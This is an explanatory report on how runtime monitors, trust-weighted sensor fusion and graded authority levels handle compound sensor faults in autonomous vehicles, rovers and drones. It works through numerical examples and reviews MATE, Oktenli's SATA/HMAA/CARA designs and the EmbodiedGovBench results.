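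Runtime assurance is the general term for designs in which a monitor checks the main controller and a backup can replace it. The monitor works without information about how the main controller chose a command, so the approach also suits neural networks. A related method, the control barrier function, limits commands gradually instead of switching to a backup. For the robot, engineers could require that the spare distance, h, shrink by no more than 0.5h per second. The robot may then use up 1 metre per second when it has 2 metres to spare, but only 0.1 metres per second when it has 0.2 metres to spare.

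Both methods depend on the measured distance. According to Or, runtime assurance assumes the monitor can check the controller against trusted safety conditions. If a hidden pallet leaves 0.8 metres of clear space but the robot's map shows 3 metres, the monitor will approve a command that leads to a collision.

A monitor can allow for uncertainty by approving a command only if it is safe at every distance within the expected error. If the robot measures 1.2 metres, give or take 0.3, the obstacle could be as close as 0.9 metres, so the robot brakes. But the hidden pallet makes the map wrong by 2.2 metres. To cover errors that large, the robot would have to brake whenever it measured less than 3.15 metres, which could make it useless in a crowded warehouse.

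### Weighting sources by trust

Trust-weighted fusion tries to improve the measurement itself by giving doubtful sources less influence. In *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) applied it to road junctions, where one computer combines reports from several agents, such as self-driving cars and roadside lidars. Their method, the multi-agent trust estimator (MATE), deals with attacks that make an agent report nonexistent vehicles, omit real ones or shift their positions.

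The computer keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for every agent and every reported object. Each score is α / (α + β), where α is the total evidence in favour and β is the total evidence against. Between updates, the scores can move back towards their starting values, because an attack can begin at any time.

At each update, the computer uses the agents' lidar data to work out what each agent should be able to see, allowing for views blocked by buildings and vehicles. If an agent reports an object, the object's α rises by the agent's trust score. If the agent should have seen the object but didn't report it, the object's β rises by the same amount. The computer then adjusts each agent's trust score according to whether the agent reported trustworthy objects.

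Suppose four agents, each with a trust score of 0.8, are watching an empty stretch of road, and one falsely reports a truck there. The truck's score, α / (α + β), starts at 0.5 because α = β = 1. The false report adds 0.8 to α, and the lack of reports from the other three agents adds 2.4 to β, so the score falls to 1.8 / 5.2, or about 0.35. The agent that reported the truck then receives 0.35 as its next piece of trust evidence, while the other three receive 0.65, so their trust scores gradually become higher than its score.

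The computer also uses trust when it updates an object's position. In the simplest version of the method, a report that would normally move the estimate by 5 metres moves it by only 1 metre if the reporting agent has a trust score of 0.2.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in the CARLA simulator with four agents. When one agent reported false, stationary objects, MATE removed 94% of the error the attack added. When two agents reported false objects that moved at random, the average reduction was 76%. The attacks were of different types, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of adding a second compromised agent. In a third test, one agent hid two real objects. The combined picture hardly changed because other agents could see those objects, but MATE still identified the compromised agent.

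The two-agent test covered a compound failure of one type and did not combine a lying agent with a silent one. Hallyburton and Pajic warn that coordinated attackers would be harder to detect. This is because matching false reports raise the score of an object that isn't there. If three of the four agents report the same false truck, α rises to 3.4 and β to 1.8, so the truck's score is 0.65. The honest agent then receives evidence of 0.35 and loses trust for correctly reporting an empty road.

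MATE can give unfavourable evidence extra weight, so trust falls quickly and recovers slowly. With a weight of three, the honest agent's missing report adds 2.4 to β and holds the false truck's score at 0.5. The numbers would be the same if the truck were real and the fourth agent were hiding it, so the weighting also gives one compromised agent more power to cast doubt on a real truck.

Highly trusted agents could outweigh a dishonest majority if engineers know in advance which agents to trust. MATE also needs overlapping views, because when only one agent can see an object, no other agent can confirm it. The tests did not cover agents that lie about their field of view. An agent could hide a truck without penalty by claiming that a wall blocks its view, although Hallyburton and Pajic expect such lies to cause disagreements that MATE might detect.

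*Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) adapted the method to groups of drones with no central computer. It also considered attacks on several drones from the same manufacturer, a plausible shared cause of failure. Each drone calculates its own trust scores, so a drone that sends different reports to different neighbours could earn a high score from one and a low score from another. The healthy drones would then disagree about which sources to use, which is the Byzantine problem in the strict sense.

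### Four levels of authority

Oktenli's designs use a trust score to decide how freely a machine may act. Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* describes a small wheeled robot that costs less than $500 to build. In the robot's software, SATA calculates trust in the sensors, HMAA converts that trust into authority, and CARA controls recovery after authority has collapsed.

The rover has four levels of authority. The speeds come from Oktenli, in *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, an undated proposal to the US defence research agency DARPA:

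| Level | What the rover may do | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | Plan and drive without an operator | 100% |
| A2 | Follow cautious paths while the software alerts an operator | 50% |
| A1 | Hold position or return to base; anything else needs supervision | 25% |
| A0 | Nothing, until an operator or a physical reset restores it | 0% |

The rover moves down a level when trust is below 0.6 and moves up only when trust is above 0.8. The gap prevents it from switching back and forth when trust fluctuates around one of the thresholds. It must also stay at each level for a minimum time before moving up, and it may not change level more than twice in any 10 seconds.

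*HMAA — Hierarchical Mission Authority Architecture* (2026) calculates authority from operator quality, confidence in the context, environmental threat and sensor trust. It multiplies a base value by a gate that depends on trust, a damping factor that depends on how trust is changing, and the trust score itself. Trust falls quickly when sensors disagree and recovers slowly.

In *Cognitive Authority Recovery Architecture (CARA)* (2026), CARA restores authority in four phases and calculates a recovery score from five kinds of evidence: how trust has changed, whether the audit records are intact, whether an operator has confirmed the recovery, whether the anomaly has cleared, and how long the lockout has lasted.

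Oktenli's documents describe several versions of these designs. The HMAA report describes five levels of authority, whereas the rover has four. On the testbed page, SATA compares sensors and combines their evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory, explained below. In *Sensor Attestation and Trust Anchoring (SATA)*, the trust score instead comes from cryptographically protected sensor records. Like the signatures discussed earlier, these records can show that a reading wasn't altered, but not that it is true. A test of one version is therefore weak evidence of how another would handle sensor faults.

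### One obstacle and three sensors

A simpler rule makes it easier to see how governance can fail. A vehicle has a camera, a radar and a lidar, and an obstacle is 20 metres ahead. The governance software ignores any silent sensor. If the remaining readings agree within 2 metres, the vehicle may drive at full speed. If two agree and a third differs, the software excludes the third and halves the speed limit. Otherwise, the vehicle stops.

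| Fault | Camera | Radar | Lidar | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20.5 | 20.2 | Full speed |
| Lidar silent | 20 | 20.5 | – | Full speed |
| Radar wrong | 20 | 35 | 20.2 | Exclude radar, half speed |
| Lidar silent and radar wrong at once | 20 | 35 | – | Stop |
| Radar excluded first, then lidar silent | 20 | Excluded | – | Full speed |
| Camera and radar both wrong | 35 | 35 | 20.2 | Exclude lidar, half speed |

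The vehicle can handle either a silent lidar or a wrong radar, but it stops when both occur at once. Three sensors can't guarantee more than that, because the 2s + m + 1 rule requires a fourth to mask both faults. Stopping is safe on a warehouse floor but may not be on a motorway.

If the lidar goes silent after the software has excluded the radar, only the camera is left. The software has no other reading to compare with the camera's, so it may let the vehicle return to full speed, even though it imposed a half-speed limit when two sensors were working. The vehicle won't necessarily crash, because the camera is still correct, but nothing would reveal a further fault.

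This would still count as a silent failure under Or's definition, which applies when a system authorises an action even though the true situation does not allow it or the evidence is insufficient. Driving on one unchecked camera meets the second condition.

Suppose the first and last rows of the table both apply. The vehicle's full speed is 10 metres per second, and its brakes respond after half a second, then slow it by 4 metres per second every second. It needs 17.5 metres to stop from full speed and 5.6 metres from half speed. At half speed, the planner brakes only when the measured distance falls to 5.6 metres. But the camera and radar both read 15 metres too far, so they still show 15 metres when the vehicle hits the obstacle. The lower speed makes the collision less severe but doesn't prevent it.

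### Fewer sensors, same speed

In the lone-camera case, earlier faults have left no redundancy, but the rule checks only whether the remaining readings agree. A simple remedy is to set the speed limit by the number of usable sensors: full speed with three that agree, half speed with two and a stop with one. The vehicle would then stop when only the camera remained, whichever fault came first.

However, the vehicle also slows when two healthy sensors would have been enough. If each sensor is independently unavailable 1% of the time, the vehicle is limited to half speed or less about 3% of the time and has to stop for an average of about one second per hour. A fourth distance sensor would reduce the number of stops but add expense and another source of faults.

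Counting sensors doesn't help if they share a cause of failure, such as one dirty windscreen in front of three cameras.

### Excluding the correct sensor

When the camera and radar both read 35 metres, they outvote the correct lidar, much as the two frozen vanes outvoted the correct one on XL Airways flight 888T. The vehicle could instead stop whenever any two sensors disagree. It would then treat the disagreement as proof of a fault without assuming that the minority sensor is wrong.

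Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of fault occurs. Suppose each sensor gives a wrong reading on its own once in 100 hours, and a shared cause makes two of them wrong together once in 100,000 hours. For every false majority, there will be about 3,000 disagreements in which the majority is right, so the vehicle would make about 3,000 needless stops to avoid one collision. At 30 seconds each, the stops would take about 25 hours. A warehouse operator might accept that, but 3,000 unexpected stops on a motorway could cause more collisions than they prevent.

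A physical check can separate some of these cases. If the vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle, the distance can't suddenly rise from 20 to 35 metres, so the software could reject the jump even if two sensors report it. But if the obstacle was a person who stepped aside, leaving a wall 35 metres away, rejecting the new reading would make the vehicle brake for an empty space. The check would also miss slow drift.

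Another option is to use the shortest credible distance instead of the majority's. The vehicle would brake based on the lidar's reading of 20.2 metres and stop in time. However, any sensor could then stop the vehicle by reporting an obstacle that isn't there, such as a radar's ghost target.

### Monitors and fallbacks that use the same bad data

A Simplex monitor would not prevent the collision if it used the same false distance of 35 metres as the planner. It would calculate that the vehicle had plenty of room to stop and leave the complex controller in charge. Even a simple controller with no software errors would not help, because the monitor would never switch to it.

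The fallback may also depend on the faulty sensors. At level A1, Oktenli's rover may return to base, which requires position and obstacle data. Level A0 disables the motors and needs no sensors, so it is a more reliable fallback for a ground vehicle, but a drone that switches off its motors will fall.

Giving the monitor its own sensor removes some of this dependence. For example, an ultrasonic sensor with a range of 6 metres could trigger the brakes without using the camera, radar or lidar. The vehicle can just stop within 6 metres from half speed, but it needs 17.5 metres from full speed. The operator would have to either drive slowly all the time or buy a longer-range sensor. The extra sensor's false alarms would also cause more needless stops.

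The rover has a separate safety controller that enforces command limits and timeouts, and its watchdog can detect when the main computer has stopped working. If the computer is working but sends a wrong distance, that distance would still arrive on time and could lead to a command within the limits.

In the DARPA proposal, Oktenli reports a formal verification in which a program checked 48,751 states of the authority design against eight safety properties. This is useful evidence that the authority logic is consistent, but it doesn't show that a trust score of 0.9 means the sensors are accurate.

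### Order and re-admission

The same two faults can stop the vehicle or leave it at full speed, depending on whether the software excluded the radar before the lidar went silent and whether it keeps the radar excluded afterwards. If it doesn't, it has to compare the radar's 35 metres with the camera's 20, so it stops the vehicle.

The rover's two thresholds create a similar dependence on history. The rover stays at A3 if trust falls from 0.9 to 0.7, but remains at a lower level if trust falls to 0.5 and then recovers to 0.7. The sensors may be in the same condition in both cases, but the speed limits differ. A tester who applies faults only to a freshly started rover will miss the second case.

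The limit of two level changes in 10 seconds could delay a necessary stop. If the rover moves one level at a time, two faults in quick succession might take it from A3 to A2 and then A1, and it would have to wait up to 10 seconds before reaching A0. The testbed's description mentions no exception for downward changes. Applying the limit only to upward changes would still prevent the rover from switching back and forth.

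Software can also start using a faulty sensor again too early. Suppose it re-admits the radar as soon as the radar's reading agrees with that of a working sensor. If the camera later drifts to 34 metres while the radar still reads 35, the two will agree, and the vehicle may drive at full speed on two wrong readings. On Malaysia Airlines flight 124, a restart had already allowed the system to use a failed accelerometer again.

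The remedy is to keep a record of excluded sensors across restarts and to re-admit a sensor only after it passes an independent test. For instance, a vehicle could check its radar against a depot wall at a known distance. CARA's gradual recovery applies similar caution to the whole machine.

A cautious system keeps healthy sensors out of use for longer. If low sun blinds a camera 30 times a day and each exclusion lasts 10 minutes, the vehicle spends five hours a day without it. Any other fault in that time becomes part of a compound failure. A shorter exclusion reduces that risk but makes it easier for an intermittent fault to return.

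### Scores that average a fault away

Combining several sensors into one trust score can hide an important fault. Oktenli's rover has five kinds of sensor. With a plain average, the score is 0.8 when one sensor is completely distrusted and the other four are fully trusted. With two completely distrusted, it is 0.6, which is still not below the threshold for a downgrade. The rover could lose its camera and lidar and keep full autonomy because its wheel encoders, motion sensor and short-range sensor were working.

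Unlike a simple average, SATA penalizes disagreement and lets a single sensor veto the result, so it may avoid this outcome. But if each of five sensors independently raises a false alarm 1% of the time, at least one will be doing so about 5% of the time, and the veto will slow the rover unnecessarily.

A better remedy is to calculate a separate score for each task. The score for detecting obstacles would include the camera and lidar but leave out the wheel encoders, which can't detect what is ahead. This requires more design work, because engineers have to decide which sensors each task depends on.

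HMAA computes authority by multiplying factors, so a high value in one can't offset a zero in another. But small reductions accumulate, so four factors of 0.9 give only 0.66. HMAA also receives sensor trust as a single number, and multiplying it by other factors can't reveal a fault that averaging has already hidden.

### Zadeh's example and Dempster's rule

Dempster–Shafer theory is another way to combine sensor readings. Each sensor divides a total belief of 1 among possible answers and may assign part of it to "don't know". Dempster's rule multiplies each belief from one sensor by each belief from the other. If two answers are compatible, the product counts towards what they have in common. The rule discards the products of incompatible answers, whose sum is the conflict K, and divides the remaining products by 1 − K so that they add up to 1.

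Lotfi Zadeh showed in 1979 that Dempster's rule for combining evidence can assign complete certainty to an answer with very little support from either source. His example involved two doctors, but the same problem arises with distance sensors. Suppose a camera assigns 0.99 to 20 metres and 0.01 to 27 metres, while a radar assigns 0.99 to 35 metres and 0.01 to 27. They overlap only at 27 metres, where the product of their beliefs is 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides by the 0.0001 that remains, which raises the belief in 27 metres to 1.

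Discounting can prevent this. If engineers consider each sensor 90% reliable, they multiply the belief values from that sensor by 0.9 and assign the remaining 0.1 to "don't know". The combined belief is then about 0.47 for 20 metres, 0.47 for 35 metres, 0.01 for 27 metres and 0.05 for "don't know", which shows a tie between 20 and 35 metres. Even with a reliability of 99%, the belief in 27 metres is only about 0.015.

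The testbed page describes SATA's trust calculation as a weighted belief function but gives no formula. If the weighting works like discounting and no sensor's weight reaches 1, SATA should avoid Zadeh's result. The result also requires at least three possible answers, so it could not arise in this form if SATA considers only two, that a sensor is trustworthy or that it is not.

Discounting doesn't solve the problem of a false majority. Suppose the camera and radar each assign 0.9 to 35 metres, the lidar assigns 0.9 to 20, and all three assign 0.1 to "don't know". The combined belief is about 0.91 for 35 metres and 0.08 for 20. Dempster's rule treats the camera and radar as independent evidence, so an error with a shared cause counts twice.

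In the DARPA proposal, Oktenli chose Dempster–Shafer theory partly because high conflict can indicate deception. In this example, the conflict K is 0.89, a clear warning. But K is also 0.89 when the camera and lidar correctly report 20 metres and only the radar is wrong, so K can be used to detect a fault but not to identify which sensor caused it.

Conflict is also a poor measure of how much redundancy is left. If the radar is wrong and the lidar returns no data, K falls to 0.81 because one pair of conflicting readings has disappeared. The warning is weaker even though the vehicle has lost the sensor that could have shown which of the other two was wrong. With only the camera left, K is zero. Software that restricted the vehicle only when conflict was high would therefore allow full speed with one sensor, as the simple rule does. The software again needs to count the remaining sensors as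 well as measure their disagreement.

### What Oktenli's simulations measured

Oktenli reports 350 simulated runs in which SATA and HMAA together had an unsafe action rate of 3.4%. The rate was 18.7% for Simplex and 42.3% for a binary threshold, which permits either full autonomy or none. These results support graded authority, but Oktenli ran the simulations and self-published the figures.

The runs covered seven scenarios, and the published rates do not separate single faults from compound ones. The overall rate of unsafe actions was 3.4%, but if each scenario had the same number of runs, all the unsafe actions could have occurred in one scenario, at a rate of about 24%. The overall rate is compatible with a serious weakness in handling compound faults.

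The proposal defines an unsafe action in the planned rover tests as one that exceeds the speed or turning limit for the current level of authority. If the simulations used the same definition, they measured whether the software obeyed its own limits. In the obstacle example, the vehicle that trusts a false distance of 35 metres could stay within its half-speed limit until it hit the obstacle, and none of its actions would count as unsafe.

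Oktenli ran 250 simulations of the drone version across five scenarios. The system detected a collapse of trust in less than 200 milliseconds and changed the level of authority in about 150 milliseconds. These times come from a simulated clock, so delays in real sensors and computers could lengthen them.

Hardware tests had not taken place by 21 March 2026, when Oktenli published *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed*. The report describes the rover as still being assembled and leaves experimental results to a second version. The DARPA proposal, which describes the rover as operational, is a request for the agency's view on whether the test plan is worth developing into a full proposal.

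The proposal calls for 75 runs, 15 in each of five scenarios, one of which is a compound attack. Fifteen runs can reveal a common failure but not a rare one. Even if no compound-attack run contained an unsafe action, the true share of runs with one could be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. The proposal would also count the transfer from simulation to hardware as successful if the rover's unsafe action rate were up to three times the simulated rate, or about 10%.

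### A benchmark with some second faults

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared four robot planners in 125 simulated household scenarios. The scenarios tested whether the planners respected restrictions, noticed changing conditions, recovered from faults, handled software updates and obeyed human interruptions. Only one planner had explicit governance rules. The other three chose actions by how feasible they seemed, pursued only the task or wrote their own control code.

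The governed planner scored 0.94 out of 1 for governance, while the others scored between 0.58 and 0.72. It completed 69.6% of its tasks, compared with 88% to 89.6% for the others. The gap was largest in scenarios with human interruptions, where it completed 52% of tasks and the others completed 92% to 100%. It may have left some of those tasks unfinished because it correctly obeyed an order to stop, so the gap doesn't measure needless stops.

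Two groups of 25 scenarios each are relevant to compound faults. In one, conditions such as sensor quality or delay changed during the task. In the other, an action failed or something blocked the robot's path. About 30% of the scenarios in each group, or roughly 15 in total, added a second disturbance or fault. The main results combine these compound scenarios with the single-fault ones.

That makes it impossible to tell how much harder a second fault made the task. The governed planner detected 88% of the changes in conditions, equivalent to missing three scenarios out of 25. If all three were among the seven or eight compound scenarios, it detected only about 60% of those, but if all three involved a single change, it detected every compound one. The code-writing planner also detected 88%, so explicit governance rules gave no advantage in detection, although the governed planner responded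 to the changes more consistently.

The recovery results are even less informative, because all four planners scored at least 0.997 out of 1, including one that simply repeated failed actions. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios did not test recovery hard enough, and suggest adding chains of faults in which a badly chosen retry breaks a safety rule. FADE also concentrated on single faults, but it at least searched for the most harmful version of each.

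Or's review offers a stricter standard for such tests, under which an action is a failure if the evidence for it was inadequate, even when nothing goes wrong. The definition doesn't depend on how many faults caused the problem, so a tester could apply it to a wrong radar, a silent lidar or both together. After reviewing eleven areas of research, Or, who heads the company STATE16, concludes that none provides a complete check between an AI model's proposed action and the hardware. His formula applies to one decision at a time, so a tester would have to add the order of the faults to distinguish a vehicle that stops from one that drives on with a single camera.
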